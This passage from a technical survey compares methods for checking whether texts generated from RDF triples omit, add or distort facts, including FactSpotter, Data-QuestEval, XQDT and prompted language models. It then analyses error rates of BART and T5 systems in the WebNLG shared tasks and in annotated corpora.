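A checker trained on triples does not need templates. *FactSpotter* (Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu, 2023) trains a small language model to decide whether a text correctly expresses a given triple. The correct examples come from datasets such as WebNLG, and the incorrect ones are made usually by changing the property or an entity in the triple, and sometimes by deleting the matching words from the text. A text's score is the average over its triples.

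FactSpotter correctly classified 95.2% of the examples made from the WebNLG 2020 test set. Across the 16 systems in the 2020 shared task, its average scores also had correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 with human ratings of correctness, coverage and relevance, compared with 0.53 to 0.59 for BLEU.

The highest value, 0.96, is for relevance, which measures whether a text states only what is in the input, even though FactSpotter checks only the input triples and cannot detect additions. It can still rank systems well on relevance because systems that omit facts also tend to add them. Human ratings of coverage and relevance had a correlation of 0.93 across systems. However, a system that covered every input fact but also invented others would receive a high FactSpotter score.

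Data-QuestEval, from 2021, checks for additions as well as omissions. One model generates questions from the triples and another tries to answer them from the text. A question that can't be answered suggests an omission. The process is then reversed, and a question from the text that can't be answered from the triples suggests an addition. The method takes many steps per text, and its results are uneven. When Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested it on crowdsourced labels for E2E outputs, it found only 14% of the texts with missing content, compared with 90% for the entailment method.

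### Training a model to label every error

XQDT, the 2026 detector by Efimov-Zhang and colleagues, is a language model that reads the triples and the text and writes a list of triples, each with one of the four labels described earlier. The researchers fine-tuned twelve versions from Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

#### How the training errors are made

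Training such a model takes tens of thousands of labelled errors, far more than people can annotate. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues therefore created errors from correct pairs of triples and texts, mostly by changing the triples and leaving the text alone. In the Blaha example, for instance, the text gives his birthplace, birth date and occupation.

- Omitted: add a triple that the text does not express, such as one about the population of San Antonio.
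- Extra: delete the birth date from the triples. The date in the text is now unsupported.
- Incorrect: replace San Antonio with San Diego in the triple, or swap the triple's subject and object.

They also created extra content by joining two related texts and keeping the triples of only one. A single example can contain several kinds of error. To make the errors plausible, they took replacements from entities and properties in similar triples. They excluded replacements too close in meaning to the original, because the text might then still be correct. They also shuffled the triples and the sentences so that position would not reveal the answer.

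The researchers inspected 180 labeled examples. The intended error was valid in 93.9% of them, but in 14.4% the pair contained another error that had no label.

#### Results on synthetic errors

The test errors came from the same procedure, applied to the WebNLG test set. For comparison, the researchers gave the same task to general-purpose language models with a prompt that defined each error and showed examples. This table gives F1 in percent for some of the models:

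| Model | Omitted | Incorrect | Extra, exact match | Extra, by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96.8 | 96.9 | 79.2 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | 96.2 | 95.2 | 69.7 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 81.7 | 78.1 | 18.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 30.8 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 51.8 | 52.3 | 13.2 | 61.5 |

GPT-5.1's score for extra content, 18.0, is low mostly because of how answers are scored. For an omitted or incorrect triple, a model can copy the answer from the input. For extra content, it has to write a new triple, and an exact match requires the same property name as in WebNLG. If the expected triple is (Abilene Regional Airport, city served, Abilene), a model that writes "serves" instead of "city served" gets no credit.

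The metric in the last column measures similarity in meaning instead. It converts each triple to a vector, pairs the reported triples with the expected ones, and gives partial credit for similar pairs. GPT-5.1 scores 72.8 on this metric, which is probably too high because two triples about the same airport can have fairly similar vectors even when they state different facts.

Moving a fine-tuned model to another dataset has the same effect. When trained only on WebNLG and tested on E2E, Qwen3-8B had an exact score of 27.7 for extra content but a similarity score of 80.7. It often found the right content but described it in WebNLG's style. Its scores for omitted and incorrect triples stayed above 90.

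#### What a synthetic test can show

A model that scores high on these errors has learned to compare triples with a text, at least for the kinds of mismatch in its training data. The scores are weaker evidence that it can detect the errors BART and T5 really make. The test texts are human-written, so they contain no "Lionsburg" and no sentence that repeats "the distributor of" five times. The filter on replacements also removes many near misses, which may be the hardest errors to detect.

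Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-8B on the synthetic errors, with an average F1 of 91.7 against 90.9. But on WebNLG texts that people had annotated for precision and recall, its F1 correlated less closely with the human F1, at 0.70 against 0.90 for the 8B model. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned patterns specific to the synthetic errors.

The advantage over prompting also shrinks on natural errors. On a small set of hand-checked KELM texts, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 68.9 and the prompted GPT-5.1 had 68.1, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the fine-tuned model's mistakes were false alarms. Its training texts stay close to the wording of the triples, so it tends to reject looser phrasing like the sentence about Rosewood.

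### Agreement with human ratings

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also compared several checkers on the same human ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the same items. The first column of figures uses the annotated precision and recall just mentioned. The second uses ratings of individual texts from the 2020 WebNLG shared task, and the third uses each system's average rating from that task.

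| Checker | Annotated precision and recall | 2020 ratings, single texts | 2020 ratings, systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQDT (Qwen3-8B) | 0.896 | 0.632 | 0.856 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.785 | 0.624 | 0.769 |
| Entailment | 0.733 | 0.632 | 0.805 |
| Data-QuestEval | 0.625 | 0.628 | 0.743 |
| FactSpotter (recall only) | 0.865 | 0.637 | 0.895 |

XQDT scores clearly higher than the other complete checkers in the first column. Part of that lead may come from selection, because Qwen3-8B scored highest on these annotations among twelve fine-tuned versions. The weakest scored 0.627, below the entailment method.

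For single texts in 2020, the choice of checker makes almost no difference. Methods as different as entailment and question answering all reach a correlation of only about 0.63 with human ratings. A likely reason is noise in the ratings. People scored each text from 0 to 100 on several criteria, and if two people would give the same text quite different scores, no checker can predict the average closely. Averaging over many texts removes much of this noise, which explains why the correlations for whole systems are higher.

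The entailment method was also competitive on E2E, with an F1 of 77.5 for detecting missing content, compared with 75.7 for XQDT. E2E has few properties, so writing a template for each by hand is easy. Neither method was good at detecting additions, with F1 scores of 31.8 and 23.3, but these low scores are hard to interpret because human annotators barely agreed on additions in this dataset.

### Prompted language models as judges

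Prompting requires no training data or templates, but it works well only with a strong model. On E2E, Llama 3.3 70B found 82% of the texts with missing content, but only 35% of its reports were right. Gemma 3 27B was even less useful because it reported an error in almost every correct text. F1 for omitted triples rose from 30.8 with GPT-4.1 to 81.7 with GPT-5.1, so models released since then may have closed more of the gap with fine-tuned detectors.

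One can also ask a model for a single rating instead of a list of errors. Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025) included such ratings when they compared 29 evaluation methods in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*. They asked Command R+, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B to rate from 1 to 3 how well a text matched its triples, and also averaged the three models' ratings.

Most of the other methods measure the similarity of two texts. They normally compare an output with a human-written reference, but here they compared it directly with the triples. The researchers used two sets of 100 texts. One came from the 2017 WebNLG shared task. The other was new, with triples about people and cities, so no model could have seen it in training. These are some of the correlations with human ratings:

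| Method | 2017 texts | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models, averaged | 0.635 | 0.716 |
| Command R+ alone | 0.518 | 0.727 |
| BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings | 0.530 | 0.713 |
| BERTScore F1, which compares word vectors | 0.421 | 0.572 |
| BLEU | 0.228 | 0.400 |

Huidrom and colleagues repeated the test after replacing underscores and other special characters in the triples with spaces. This improved the results of most similarity measures, and BLEURT rose to 0.733 on the new texts, the best result of all. On the 2017 texts, however, the result for the three language models' averaged ratings fell from 0.635 to 0.367. Huidrom and colleagues think that the models had seen this public dataset in training, and that the changed format made it harder for them to recognise which texts and triples belonged together. The change hardly affected the averaged ratings on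 the new texts, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the 0.635 partly reflects memorisation, and tests on public WebNLG data may also overstate the performance of other language models.

The ranking of the best methods is uncertain. With 100 texts, a correlation of 0.733 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.81, which includes the results for Command R+ and the averaged models. The comparison shows that general similarity measures are a poor substitute for a checker, but it left out entity matching, the entailment method, FactSpotter and XQDT, so it doesn't show how good the specialised checkers are.

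### Choosing a checker

The best choice depends on what the user will do with the result:

| Purpose | Suitable checker | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Find missing entities quickly, or select texts for annotators | Entity matching | Accepts misspelt names and wrong properties |
| Check texts from a new domain without training a model | Entailment, or a strong prompted model | Bad templates, or too many reported errors |
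| Rank systems by how well they cover the input | FactSpotter | Cannot detect additions |
| Find out which facts are wrong and how | XQDT with Qwen3-8B, or a strong prompted model | False alarms on loose wording |

For the last purpose, the choice between the two models should depend on how much harm a missed error would do. On the hand-checked KELM texts, GPT-5.1 found more of the errors, while Qwen3-8B raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5.1 is the better first filter if a person will review every report, and Qwen3-8B is better if a program will act on the reports directly.

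A checker's reports become less reliable as the generation model improves. Suppose a checker flags 70% of omitted entities and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If a model omits 100 of 1,000 entities, the checker reports 70 real omissions and 18 false ones, for a precision of 0.80. If a better model omits only 10, the same checker reports 7 real omissions and about 20 false ones, and precision falls to 0.26. Entity matching showed this pattern in the shared tasks, where false alarms were most common for the best systems.

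A raw count of reported errors is therefore a poor estimate of an error rate. A small hand-labelled sample allows a correction:

estimated errors = reported errors × precision / recall

Entity matching had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.66 on BART's outputs, so 1,000 reported omissions would correspond to about 790 real ones (1,000 × 0.52 / 0.66). It is better to measure precision and recall again for each new model. The sample should include texts that the checker passed, because otherwise recall will look too high. The same sample is also the best place to count additions, which no current checker detects reliably.

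## Error rates in the WebNLG shared tasks

In 2021, Faille and colleagues ran their entity matching program on the outputs of all 25 systems from the 2017 and 2020 WebNLG shared tasks, including the organisers' baselines. For each system, they counted the texts with at least one undetected entity, meaning an entity the program found no mention of. These counts include false alarms, so they are not error rates.

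The results cover only those two years. Performance has since improved, particularly in English, but models still add and omit information, according to *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning* (Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent, 2025).

### Texts with undetected entities

Among the nine systems from 2017, the share of texts with an undetected entity ranged from 10% to 77%. Among the 16 systems from 2020, it ranged from 3% to 51%, with a mean of 17% and a median of 10%. Without three weak systems (NILC, ORANGE and UPC-POE), the 2020 mean would also be about 10%.

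The 2017 systems predate BART and T5. The lowest rate that year came from a system based on statistical machine translation, and the highest from the organisers' neural baseline. The system with the highest BLEU had an undetected entity in 24% of its texts.

Pretraining probably explains part of the improvement, but the two years are not directly comparable because the 2020 organisers collected a new test set and moved the five categories that had been unseen in 2017 into the training data. FORGe, a rule-based generator that took part in both years, improved without any pretraining. Its rate fell from 12% in 2017 to 7% in 2020, when the organisers ran the same version with updated templates and word lists.

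The following table lists the 2020 systems that used pretraining. Percentages are shares of the 1,779 test inputs.

| System | Model | What the team added or changed | Texts with an undetected entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBConvAI | BART | Second round of pretraining on sentences paired with extracted relations | 158 (9%) |
| cuni-ufal | mBART, a multilingual BART | Little beyond fine-tuning | 182 (10%) |
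| Amazon | T5 | A separate model that orders the triples | 185 (10%) |
| OSU | T5 | Experiments with choosing among several candidate texts | 185 (10%) |
| CycleGT | T5 | Training on texts and triples that were not paired | 266 (15%) |
| NUIG-DSI | T5 | Extra pretraining on WebNLG and DBpedia abstracts | 283 (16%) |
| bt5 | T5 | Joint training on English and Russian | 354 (20%) |
| TGen | T5 | A separate model that orders the triples | 400 (22%) |
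| NILC | BART | Lowercase input without separators | 640 (36%) |
| ORANGE | The team's own model | Pretraining similar to BART's | 846 (48%) |

Faille and colleagues also label Huawei (4%) and UPC-POE (51%) as T5 systems. The table omits both because Castro Ferreira and colleagues don't mention T5 in their description of either system.

### Systems built on the same model

The rates for BART range from 9% to 48%, but the highest, for ORANGE, is weak evidence about the BART that Facebook released. The shared task's overview and Faille and colleagues both list ORANGE as a BART system. However, the team's paper, *Denoising Pre-Training and Data Augmentation Strategies for Enhanced RDF Verbalization with Transformers* (Montella, Fabre and colleagues, 2020), describes a smaller model that the team pretrained itself. They removed function words from 57 million Wikipedia sentences and trained the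 model to restore them. For example, it had to recover a full sentence from "1860 few streets north 42nd graded." They also pretrained it on triples that a program had extracted from such sentences, and restricted its vocabulary to words and word pieces from WebNLG.

Only FBConvAI and NILC fine-tuned the original English BART, and their rates were 9% and 36%. FBConvAI's team compared several ways of linearising the graph, including one with brackets, and collected suitable phrases for the properties. In a second round of pretraining, they also trained the model to turn relations into sentences before fine-tuning it on WebNLG.

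Sobrevilla Cabezudo and Pardo (2020), in *NILC at WebNLG+*, took a much simpler approach. They lowercased the triples, joined them without separators and fine-tuned BART-large for five epochs, or passes through the data. They suggest two reasons for their weak results. The model may not have detected where one triple ended and the next began, although putting a full stop between triples did not help. Updating all of BART's parameters may also have damaged what it had learned in pretraining. But Kale and Rastogi updated all of T5's parameters too, and their model performed well on unfamiliar subject areas, so the second reason is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

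Two other choices could have contributed, though nobody tested either. The team limited inputs to 100 tokens, which may have cut the last triples off the longest ones. It also used lowercase names, which look different from the names in BART's pretraining data.

The T5 systems differ less, but their rates still range from 10% to 22%. Amazon and TGen both used a separate model to order the triples before T5 wrote the text, yet TGen's rate was more than twice as high. TGen also produced 32 texts with four or more undetected entities, while the other eight systems built on released models produced six in total. TGen's team had trained the ordering model to prefer whichever order led to the highest BLEU. BLEU penalises missing facts only weakly, but it is unknown whether this caused the problem.

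Faille and colleagues noticed that four of the five non-rule-based systems with rates below 11% could also generate Russian. Learning two languages is unlikely to explain their low rates, because OSU used T5 for English and a different model for Russian, and cuni-ufal fine-tuned a separate model for each language. The bt5 team did train one model on both languages, but its rate was 20%.

Each team changed several things at once, so the shared task cannot isolate the effect of any one choice. It does show that the choice between BART and T5 poorly predicts how many entities a system leaves out.

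### Correcting for false alarms

To find out how many undetected entities were really missing, Faille and colleagues read about 500 of the flagged texts from five systems. For each system, they calculated the share of reported entities that were in the text after all. The last column below uses this share to estimate the proportion of texts with a missing entity:

corrected rate = flagged texts × (1 − share of false alarms) / all texts

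| System | Flagged texts | False alarms | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RALI (rule-based) | 51 (2.9%) | 100% | 0% |
| Huawei | 66 (3.7%) | 81% | 0.7% |
| FBConvAI | 158 (8.9%) | 52% | 4.3% |
| bt5 | 354 (19.9%) | 49% | 10.1% |
| ORANGE | 846 (47.6%) | 13% | 41.4% |

For FBConvAI, the corrected rate is 158 × 0.48 / 1,779 = 0.043, which would mean that about 76 of its texts, or one in 23, lack an entity. The correction roughly halves the rates for FBConvAI and bt5 but barely changes ORANGE's, so ORANGE's rate goes from about five times FBConvAI's to nearly ten times.

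These estimates are rough for several reasons:

- The formula applies a share of entities to a number of texts. This works well for FBConvAI, because 154 of its 158 flagged texts had only one undetected entity. A text with two is faulty if either is missing, so the formula gives too low a rate for ORANGE. If false alarms occur independently, its rate would be about 43%.
- The researchers selected texts by their number of undetected entities. For bt5 and ORANGE, they looked at texts with one, three or five, so they checked none of the texts with two.
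- The same entity can occur in many inputs. RALI's 51 flagged texts involved only nine distinct entities, and the program failed to recognise any of them. One missing synonym can therefore change the share of false alarms considerably.
- The correction removes false alarms but does not add the omissions that the program overlooked. With the recall of 0.66 measured on the 2024 corpus, FBConvAI's rate would be about 6.5% instead of 4.3%.

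The other systems were not checked manually. If half of the reports for Amazon and OSU were also false, about 5% of their texts would omit an entity. This is a guess based on FBConvAI, which had a similar raw rate.

### Ratings by people

The organisers of the 2020 task also collected human ratings. They drew 178 inputs from the test set, keeping the proportions of small and large inputs, and had three crowdworkers rate every system's text for each one. The raters moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed that the text met each criterion. Three of the criteria concern content:

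- Data coverage: the text describes all the properties in the input.
- Relevance: the text describes only properties that are in the input.
- Correctness: for the properties it describes, the text gives the right subject and object.

The other two, text structure and fluency, concern the quality of the writing.

Crowdsourced ratings need to be checked for unreliable raters. Castro Ferreira and colleagues identified 21, who had submitted about a quarter of the English data. Some gave the same score for everything, and many spent only 10 to 20 seconds on a task. The organisers collected most of these ratings again and discarded the rest.

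The table gives average scores for the human-written reference texts, the main rule-based systems and the systems from the earlier table:

| Texts | Method | Coverage | Relevance | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | People | 95.4 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 89.8 |
| DANGNT-SGU | Rules | 95.3 | 94.9 | 92.5 | 78.6 |
| RALI | Rules | 95.2 | 94.8 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| FORGe, 2020 version | Rules | 92.9 | 93.8 | 91.8 | 82.4 |
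| OSU | T5 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 93.4 | 90.1 |
| Amazon | T5 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 93.5 | 90.3 |
| bt5 | T5 | 93.8 | 95.2 | 93.6 | 88.7 |
| NUIG-DSI | T5 | 92.1 | 94.1 | 92.1 | 88.9 |
| CycleGT | T5 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 84.8 |
| TGen | T5 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| cuni-ufal | mBART | 93.3 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 87.6 |
| FBConvAI | BART | 93.2 | 93.9 | 92.7 | 90.8 |
| NILC | BART | 81.6 | 83.5 | 76.7 | 74.9 |
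| ORANGE | Own model | 80.0 | 79.9 | 75.0 | 75.7 |

The rule-based systems covered the input about as well as people did, but their texts were noticeably less fluent. The OSU and Amazon systems did not differ significantly from the human references on any of the five criteria, including coverage and fluency.

Castro Ferreira and colleagues conclude that BART systems had lower data coverage, while T5 systems performed like rule-based ones. The evidence for this is weak. FBConvAI, a BART system, scored about two points below OSU but above three of the six T5 systems. The other low scores for BART come from NILC, which had a simple set-up, and ORANGE, which did not use the released BART.

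An entity count ignores properties, so it can make a system look better than it is. Huawei's system had almost no missing entities after correction, yet raters gave it only 84.7 for coverage and 80.8 for correctness. Its team had replaced names with placeholders before generation and put the names back afterwards, which reliably gets names into a text even when the text states the wrong facts about them.

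The two measures also conflict for bt5, whose corrected rate of missing entities was more than twice FBConvAI's but whose ratings for coverage and correctness were slightly higher. One reason may be that raters judged coverage by properties, so a text could score well despite a badly garbled name. The ratings also come from only a tenth of the test inputs.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The systems differ sharply in ways that average scores for the whole test set do not show. The next table gives the ratings for each of the three parts of the test set, with coverage before correctness in each cell.

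| Texts | Seen categories | Unseen entities | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 95.5 / 93.4 | 96.0 / 95.2 | 95.2 / 94.2 |
| Amazon (T5) | 94.1 / 93.7 | 95.5 / 94.7 | 94.1 / 92.9 |
| FBConvAI (BART) | 93.5 / 93.5 | 93.5 / 94.0 | 92.8 / 91.7 |
| NILC (BART) | 94.4 / 93.1 | 84.9 / 78.3 | 72.2 / 65.9 |
| ORANGE (own model) | 92.6 / 91.5 | 78.1 / 71.3 | 72.9 / 66.3 |

On familiar categories, NILC was as good as the best systems. Its coverage was one point higher than FBConvAI's, but that difference is not meaningful with 54 texts in this part of the sample. On new categories, NILC's coverage fell by 22 points and its correctness by 27. ORANGE declined in much the same way, while Amazon and FBConvAI hardly changed.

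NILC's high overall error rate therefore comes mostly from its failure on unfamiliar input. Its team could not have detected this failure from the development set. FBConvAI started from the same pretrained model, BART, and its performance did not decline on unfamiliar input, so BART alone does not explain the failure.

TGen shows the opposite pattern, with coverage of 81.7 on familiar categories, 93.6 on new entities and 89.9 on new categories. Unfamiliar data cannot explain the lower score on familiar categories, so the cause is more likely its ordering step or another part of its pipeline.

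### Why 93 out of 100 does not mean 7% missing

FBConvAI's coverage score of 93.2 reflects how strongly raters agreed with a statement, which they indicated on a slider. It doesn't mean that the texts omitted about 7% of the facts, because raters were not asked to count facts, and a cautious rater might give 90 to a complete text.

FORGe's developers wrote a template for every property in the data and made sure that the system covered them all. It skipped only redundant facts, such as a person being dead when another triple gives the date of death. It still scored 92.9 for coverage, almost the same as FBConvAI. Even the human-written references scored only 95.4, so the practical maximum is about 95.

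An average also does not show how the errors are distributed, which would matter a great deal to a user of the system. A system can average 93 because every text scored 93, or because nine texts in ten scored 100 and the tenth scored 30.

Because raters use the scale differently, the organisers standardised each rater's scores before ranking the systems. They subtracted the rater's average from each score and divided by the rater's standard deviation. After standardisation, FORGe ranked above FBConvAI for coverage, although its raw average was slightly lower. The raw averages are therefore best read as distances from the references, with FBConvAI about 2 points below them and NILC about 14.

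Individual ratings can be badly wrong. Faille's thesis gives the example of a text about the song "Mermaid" by the band Train. The program found only two of the seven input entities, the song and its release date. The text left out both genres and the running time, and named the band as the songwriter instead of Espen Lind. It also turned the title of the preceding song, "This'll Be My Year", into "a ll Be My My Year". Raters gave this text 99.3 for data coverage and 99 for correctness.

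Faille and colleagues found only four texts from 2020 that scored above 80 on at least one content criterion although the program had detected fewer than 40% of their entities. All four were indeed missing entities. Conversely, 20 texts scored below 30 on at least one criterion although the program had found more than 90% of their entities. Fifteen had wrong or invented properties, two had serious spelling or repetition problems, and three were correct texts that the raters had misjudged.

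### Additions

Faille and colleagues also ran their search for added names on the outputs and checked the results by hand. Added names were much less common than undetected entities. The eight systems other than NILC that were built on released models each had between 3 and 19 affected texts, at most 1.1% of the test set. FBConvAI had 11, Amazon 9 and bt5 17. NILC had 99 (5.6%) and ORANGE 288 (16%).

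The check mattered most for bt5, for which the program had reported 36 texts. The counts also include repeated mistakes. OSU's 20 reported texts involved only three distinct added entities.

The true number of additions must be higher, since this search covers only names. UPC-POE, for example, had four texts with a confirmed addition, although 51% of its texts had an undetected entity. Raters gave its texts only 82.1 for relevance, against 94.4 for the references, so they probably contained unsupported statements that did not involve a new name.

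### High BLEU with missing entities

In 2020, five of the eight systems with the highest BLEU scores were not among the eight with the fewest texts flagged for an undetected entity. These five, all based on T5, had BLEU scores between 0.45 and 0.54, and 10% to 22% of their texts were flagged. RALI had a lower BLEU score, 0.40, but the manual check confirmed no missing entities in its flagged texts.

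The same mismatch occurs in individual texts. Among the 470 rated texts from 2020 with at least one undetected entity, the human coverage score had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of detected entities and 0.30 with BLEU.

Two of the outputs described earlier had respectable BLEU scores. NUIG-DSI's text about *The Quine Tapes*, which left out three facts, scored 0.41. CycleGT's text, which put a monument in the wrong county, scored 0.45.

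A third example, from NUIG-DSI, concerns the Acharya Institute of Technology in Bangalore, India. One input triple recorded that the All India Council for Technical Education had given the institute its status as a technical campus, and another that this council was in Mumbai. The output included the institute's full address in Bangalore and its director's name, but then contradicted the address with "it is located in Mumbai". It never mentioned the council, so both of the facts about it were lost.

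Its BLEU score was 0.48, close to the system's overall score of 0.52. The model had copied the long address almost word for word, which probably supplied many of the matching sequences. The program found four of the six entities. It did not find the council or, probably, Bangalore, which appears in the text only as part of the address. If so, its report that the council was omitted was correct, and its report about Bangalore was a false alarm.

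## Error rates from annotation of individual errors

People have to check each text against its input and mark every error to get error counts, which slider ratings do not provide. Few researchers have done this for BART and T5. The omission rates they report for fine-tuned models range from one text in ten to more than six in ten, and much of that range comes from differences in how they selected and counted the texts.

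### Five models compared by type of error

The most detailed comparison of error types is Yin and Wan's *How Do Seq2Seq Models Perform on End-to-End Data-to-Text Generation?* (2022), which tested five models on WebNLG and three other datasets. Two were Transformers, like BART and T5, but without pretraining. One of these had a copy mechanism, which lets the decoder take a word directly from the input instead of generating it from the vocabulary. The other three were pretrained: T5-small (60 million parameters), T5-base (220 million) and BART-base (139 million).

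Annotators marked the errors in each model's texts for 80 inputs per dataset, or 1,600 texts in total. They gave every error a severity and one of eight types. The main types for content are:

- Omission: a key point from the input is missing.
- Intrinsic inaccuracy: the text distorts something from the input.
- Extrinsic inaccuracy: the text contains something that is not in the input.
- Addition: the text contains unnecessary or irrelevant fragments of the input.

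A fifth content type covers positive statements that became negative, or the reverse. The remaining three are repetition, wrong word forms and wrong word order.

In one example, the input gave Round Rock as the largest city in Williamson County, Texas, and Georgetown as the county seat. The output gave Georgetown as the largest city. Yin and Wan count this as an intrinsic inaccuracy, and also as an omission because the text does not mention the county seat.

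The published results are penalties, not counts of errors:

penalty = 100 × Σ (severity × length of the error in words) / total number of words

Severity is 1 for a minor error, 3 for a major one and 7 for a critical one. An omission has no length, so it counts as one word. The overall score is 100 minus all the penalties. These are the results for WebNLG, without the three types whose penalties were all below 1:

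| Model | Omission | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Addition | Repetition | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.03 | 10.44 | 1.89 | 1.02 | 2.84 | 76.3 |
| Transformer with copying | 7.27 | 6.38 | 0 | 3.90 | 2.69 | 78.8 |
| T5-small | 0.81 | 4.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 93.9 |
| T5-base | 1.49 | 3.50 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 94.1 |
| BART-base | 1.66 | 4.45 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 93.4 |

The omission penalties convert roughly into error counts. WebNLG texts average 22.3 words, so 80 of them contain about 1,780 words. BART-base's penalty of 1.66 therefore corresponds to about 30 severity points, which could be ten major omissions or four critical ones. By the same calculation, the plain Transformer's penalty corresponds to about 42 major omissions or 18 critical ones.

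A garbled name of four words receives four times the penalty of an omission of the same severity, so the high figures for intrinsic inaccuracy partly reflect the length of the errors. The penalties therefore do not show which type of error is most frequent.

Pretraining made by far the biggest difference. The three pretrained models had omission penalties 76% to 88% lower than the plain Transformer's. Model size mattered much less on WebNLG. T5-base and T5-small were only 0.2 points apart, and T5-base had the higher omission penalty, but that difference amounts to about four major errors in 80 texts and could easily be chance. Yin and Wan call size a critical factor, and T5-base did beat T5-small by ten points on E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions.

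Yin and Wan also conclude that copying reduces omissions but increases additions. Their results support this overall, but on WebNLG the omission penalty rose slightly, from 7.03 to 7.27. It fell on the other three datasets, most of all on ToTTo (from 19.74 to 7.48), which asks for a sentence about highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table. On WebNLG, copying mainly helped the model reproduce input content accurately, and the intrinsic penalty fell by four points.

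The copy mechanism increased additions, but the extra material came from the input. Yin and Wan suggest that the decoder has trouble stopping once it starts copying a long sequence. Information with no basis in the input counts as an extrinsic inaccuracy, and the penalty for these errors decreased on all four datasets, so copying made these models less likely to invent facts. Neither Transformer was pretrained, so the result does not show whether a copy mechanism would help BART or T5.

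The scores may be somewhat too favourable, because badly garbled texts were probably the most likely to be removed. Annotators could reject texts that confused them, and Yin and Wan replaced any text on which two annotators' scores differed too much.

### Omissions and distortions in BART's texts

Faille and colleagues ran their entity matching program on all 71,644 texts in the 2024 corpus of BART outputs. Annotators checked only 12,886 of these texts, each flagged because the program had failed to detect at least one entity. The published percentages are shares of these flagged texts. In the WebNLG test set, for example, annotators found an omission in 2,146 of 3,440 flagged texts (62%). BART had produced 6,367 distinct texts for the test set, and the program had flagged nothing in the other 2,927.

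The annotators did check every flagged text from WebNLG, so it is possible to recalculate the rates over all texts:

| Inputs | Distinct texts | Flagged by the program | With an omission | With an omission or distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 35,373 | 5,526 (16%) | 1,285 (3.6%) | 1,892 (5.3%) |
| Development | 4,534 | 661 (15%) | 170 (3.7%) | 255 (5.6%) |
| Test | 6,367 | 3,440 (54%) | 2,146 (34%) | 3,194 (50%) |

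BART omits an entity in at least a third of its test texts, and omits or distorts one in at least half. On its training inputs, the rates are about 4% and 5%. The development set contains only familiar categories, and its rates are almost the same as those for the training set, with an error in one text out of 18. Checking the model only on development data would therefore greatly underestimate its error rate on the test set.

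These rates are minimums, because the texts that the program passed may contain errors. It accepts misspellings such as "Donosan Bears", so it probably missed many distortions. The training rate is more sensitive to missed errors than the test rate, because the program passed 84% of the training texts. If one in 50 of the texts it passed had an error, the training rate would rise from 5% to 7%, but the test rate only from 50% to 51%.

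Omitted entities outnumber distorted ones on the training inputs (1,374 to 734), but distorted entities are more common on the test inputs (4,746 to 3,087). At least 40% of the test texts contain a distortion, compared with 2% of the training texts.

Two-thirds of the flagged training texts had no omission or distortion, compared with 7% of the flagged test texts, a pattern expected of an imperfect checker. The program flagged test texts at about three times the rate of training texts, but the actual error rate was more than nine times as high in the test texts.

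#### Why half of the test texts is probably too high

Compared with a random sample of BART's output, the corpus gives more weight to large graphs and to graphs whose text changed with the order of the triples. Both are likely to have more errors. Faille and colleagues gave the model each graph with its triples in several orders, using every possible order for graphs with two or three triples and up to six random orders for larger graphs. They then removed duplicate texts, so each graph counts once for every distinct text it produced.

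In a separate run, the researchers used greedy decoding to generate one text for each of the 1,779 test inputs. The program flagged 844 of these texts, or 47%, compared with 54% before. If the same proportions of flagged texts had real errors, about 30% of all the texts would have an omission and 44% would have an omission or distortion.

The model, BART-large fine-tuned for 12 epochs without separators between the triples, was also weak, with a BLEU score of only 0.31. Faille and colleagues describe this score as comparable to NILC's in the 2020 shared task and lower than those of the BART teams that used additional pretraining. The corpus is a good source of errors to study, but its error rates are for one weak model and don't describe BART in general.

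### BART on graphs from KELM

The corpus also includes 25,370 texts that BART generated from the unfamiliar graphs in KELM. The program flagged 23,533 of these (93%), but annotators checked only 3,259 of them and found an omission in 2,648 (81%).

If the checked texts are typical of the flagged ones, about 75% of all the KELM texts have an omission (0.81 × 23,533 / 25,370). This extrapolation is much less certain than the WebNLG rates because Faille and colleagues do not explain how they chose the checked texts. Dividing by all the texts, as for WebNLG, would give a minimum of 10%, which is uninformative because most of the flagged texts remained unchecked.

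The published KELM count for distortions looks wrong. It is 3,167 texts, the same as the count for texts with an omission or a distortion, which would mean that every text with an omission also had a distortion. In the WebNLG test set, by contrast, 638 texts had only omissions. One of the two KELM counts may be a copying error, so the omission count is safer to use.

### T5-small on the same inputs

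Faille and colleagues repeated the procedure with T5-small, but without any manual annotation. The following table therefore compares texts with at least one undetected entity, including false alarms:

| Inputs | BART-large | T5-small |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG training | 16% | 19% |
| WebNLG development | 15% | 19% |
| WebNLG test | 54% | 37% |
| KELM graphs | 93% | 72% |

T5-small had slightly more flagged texts than BART-large on familiar inputs and far fewer on unfamiliar ones, although it has less than a sixth of the parameters. On the KELM graphs, about half as many entities went undetected in T5-small's texts (29,596, compared with 57,655 for BART-large).

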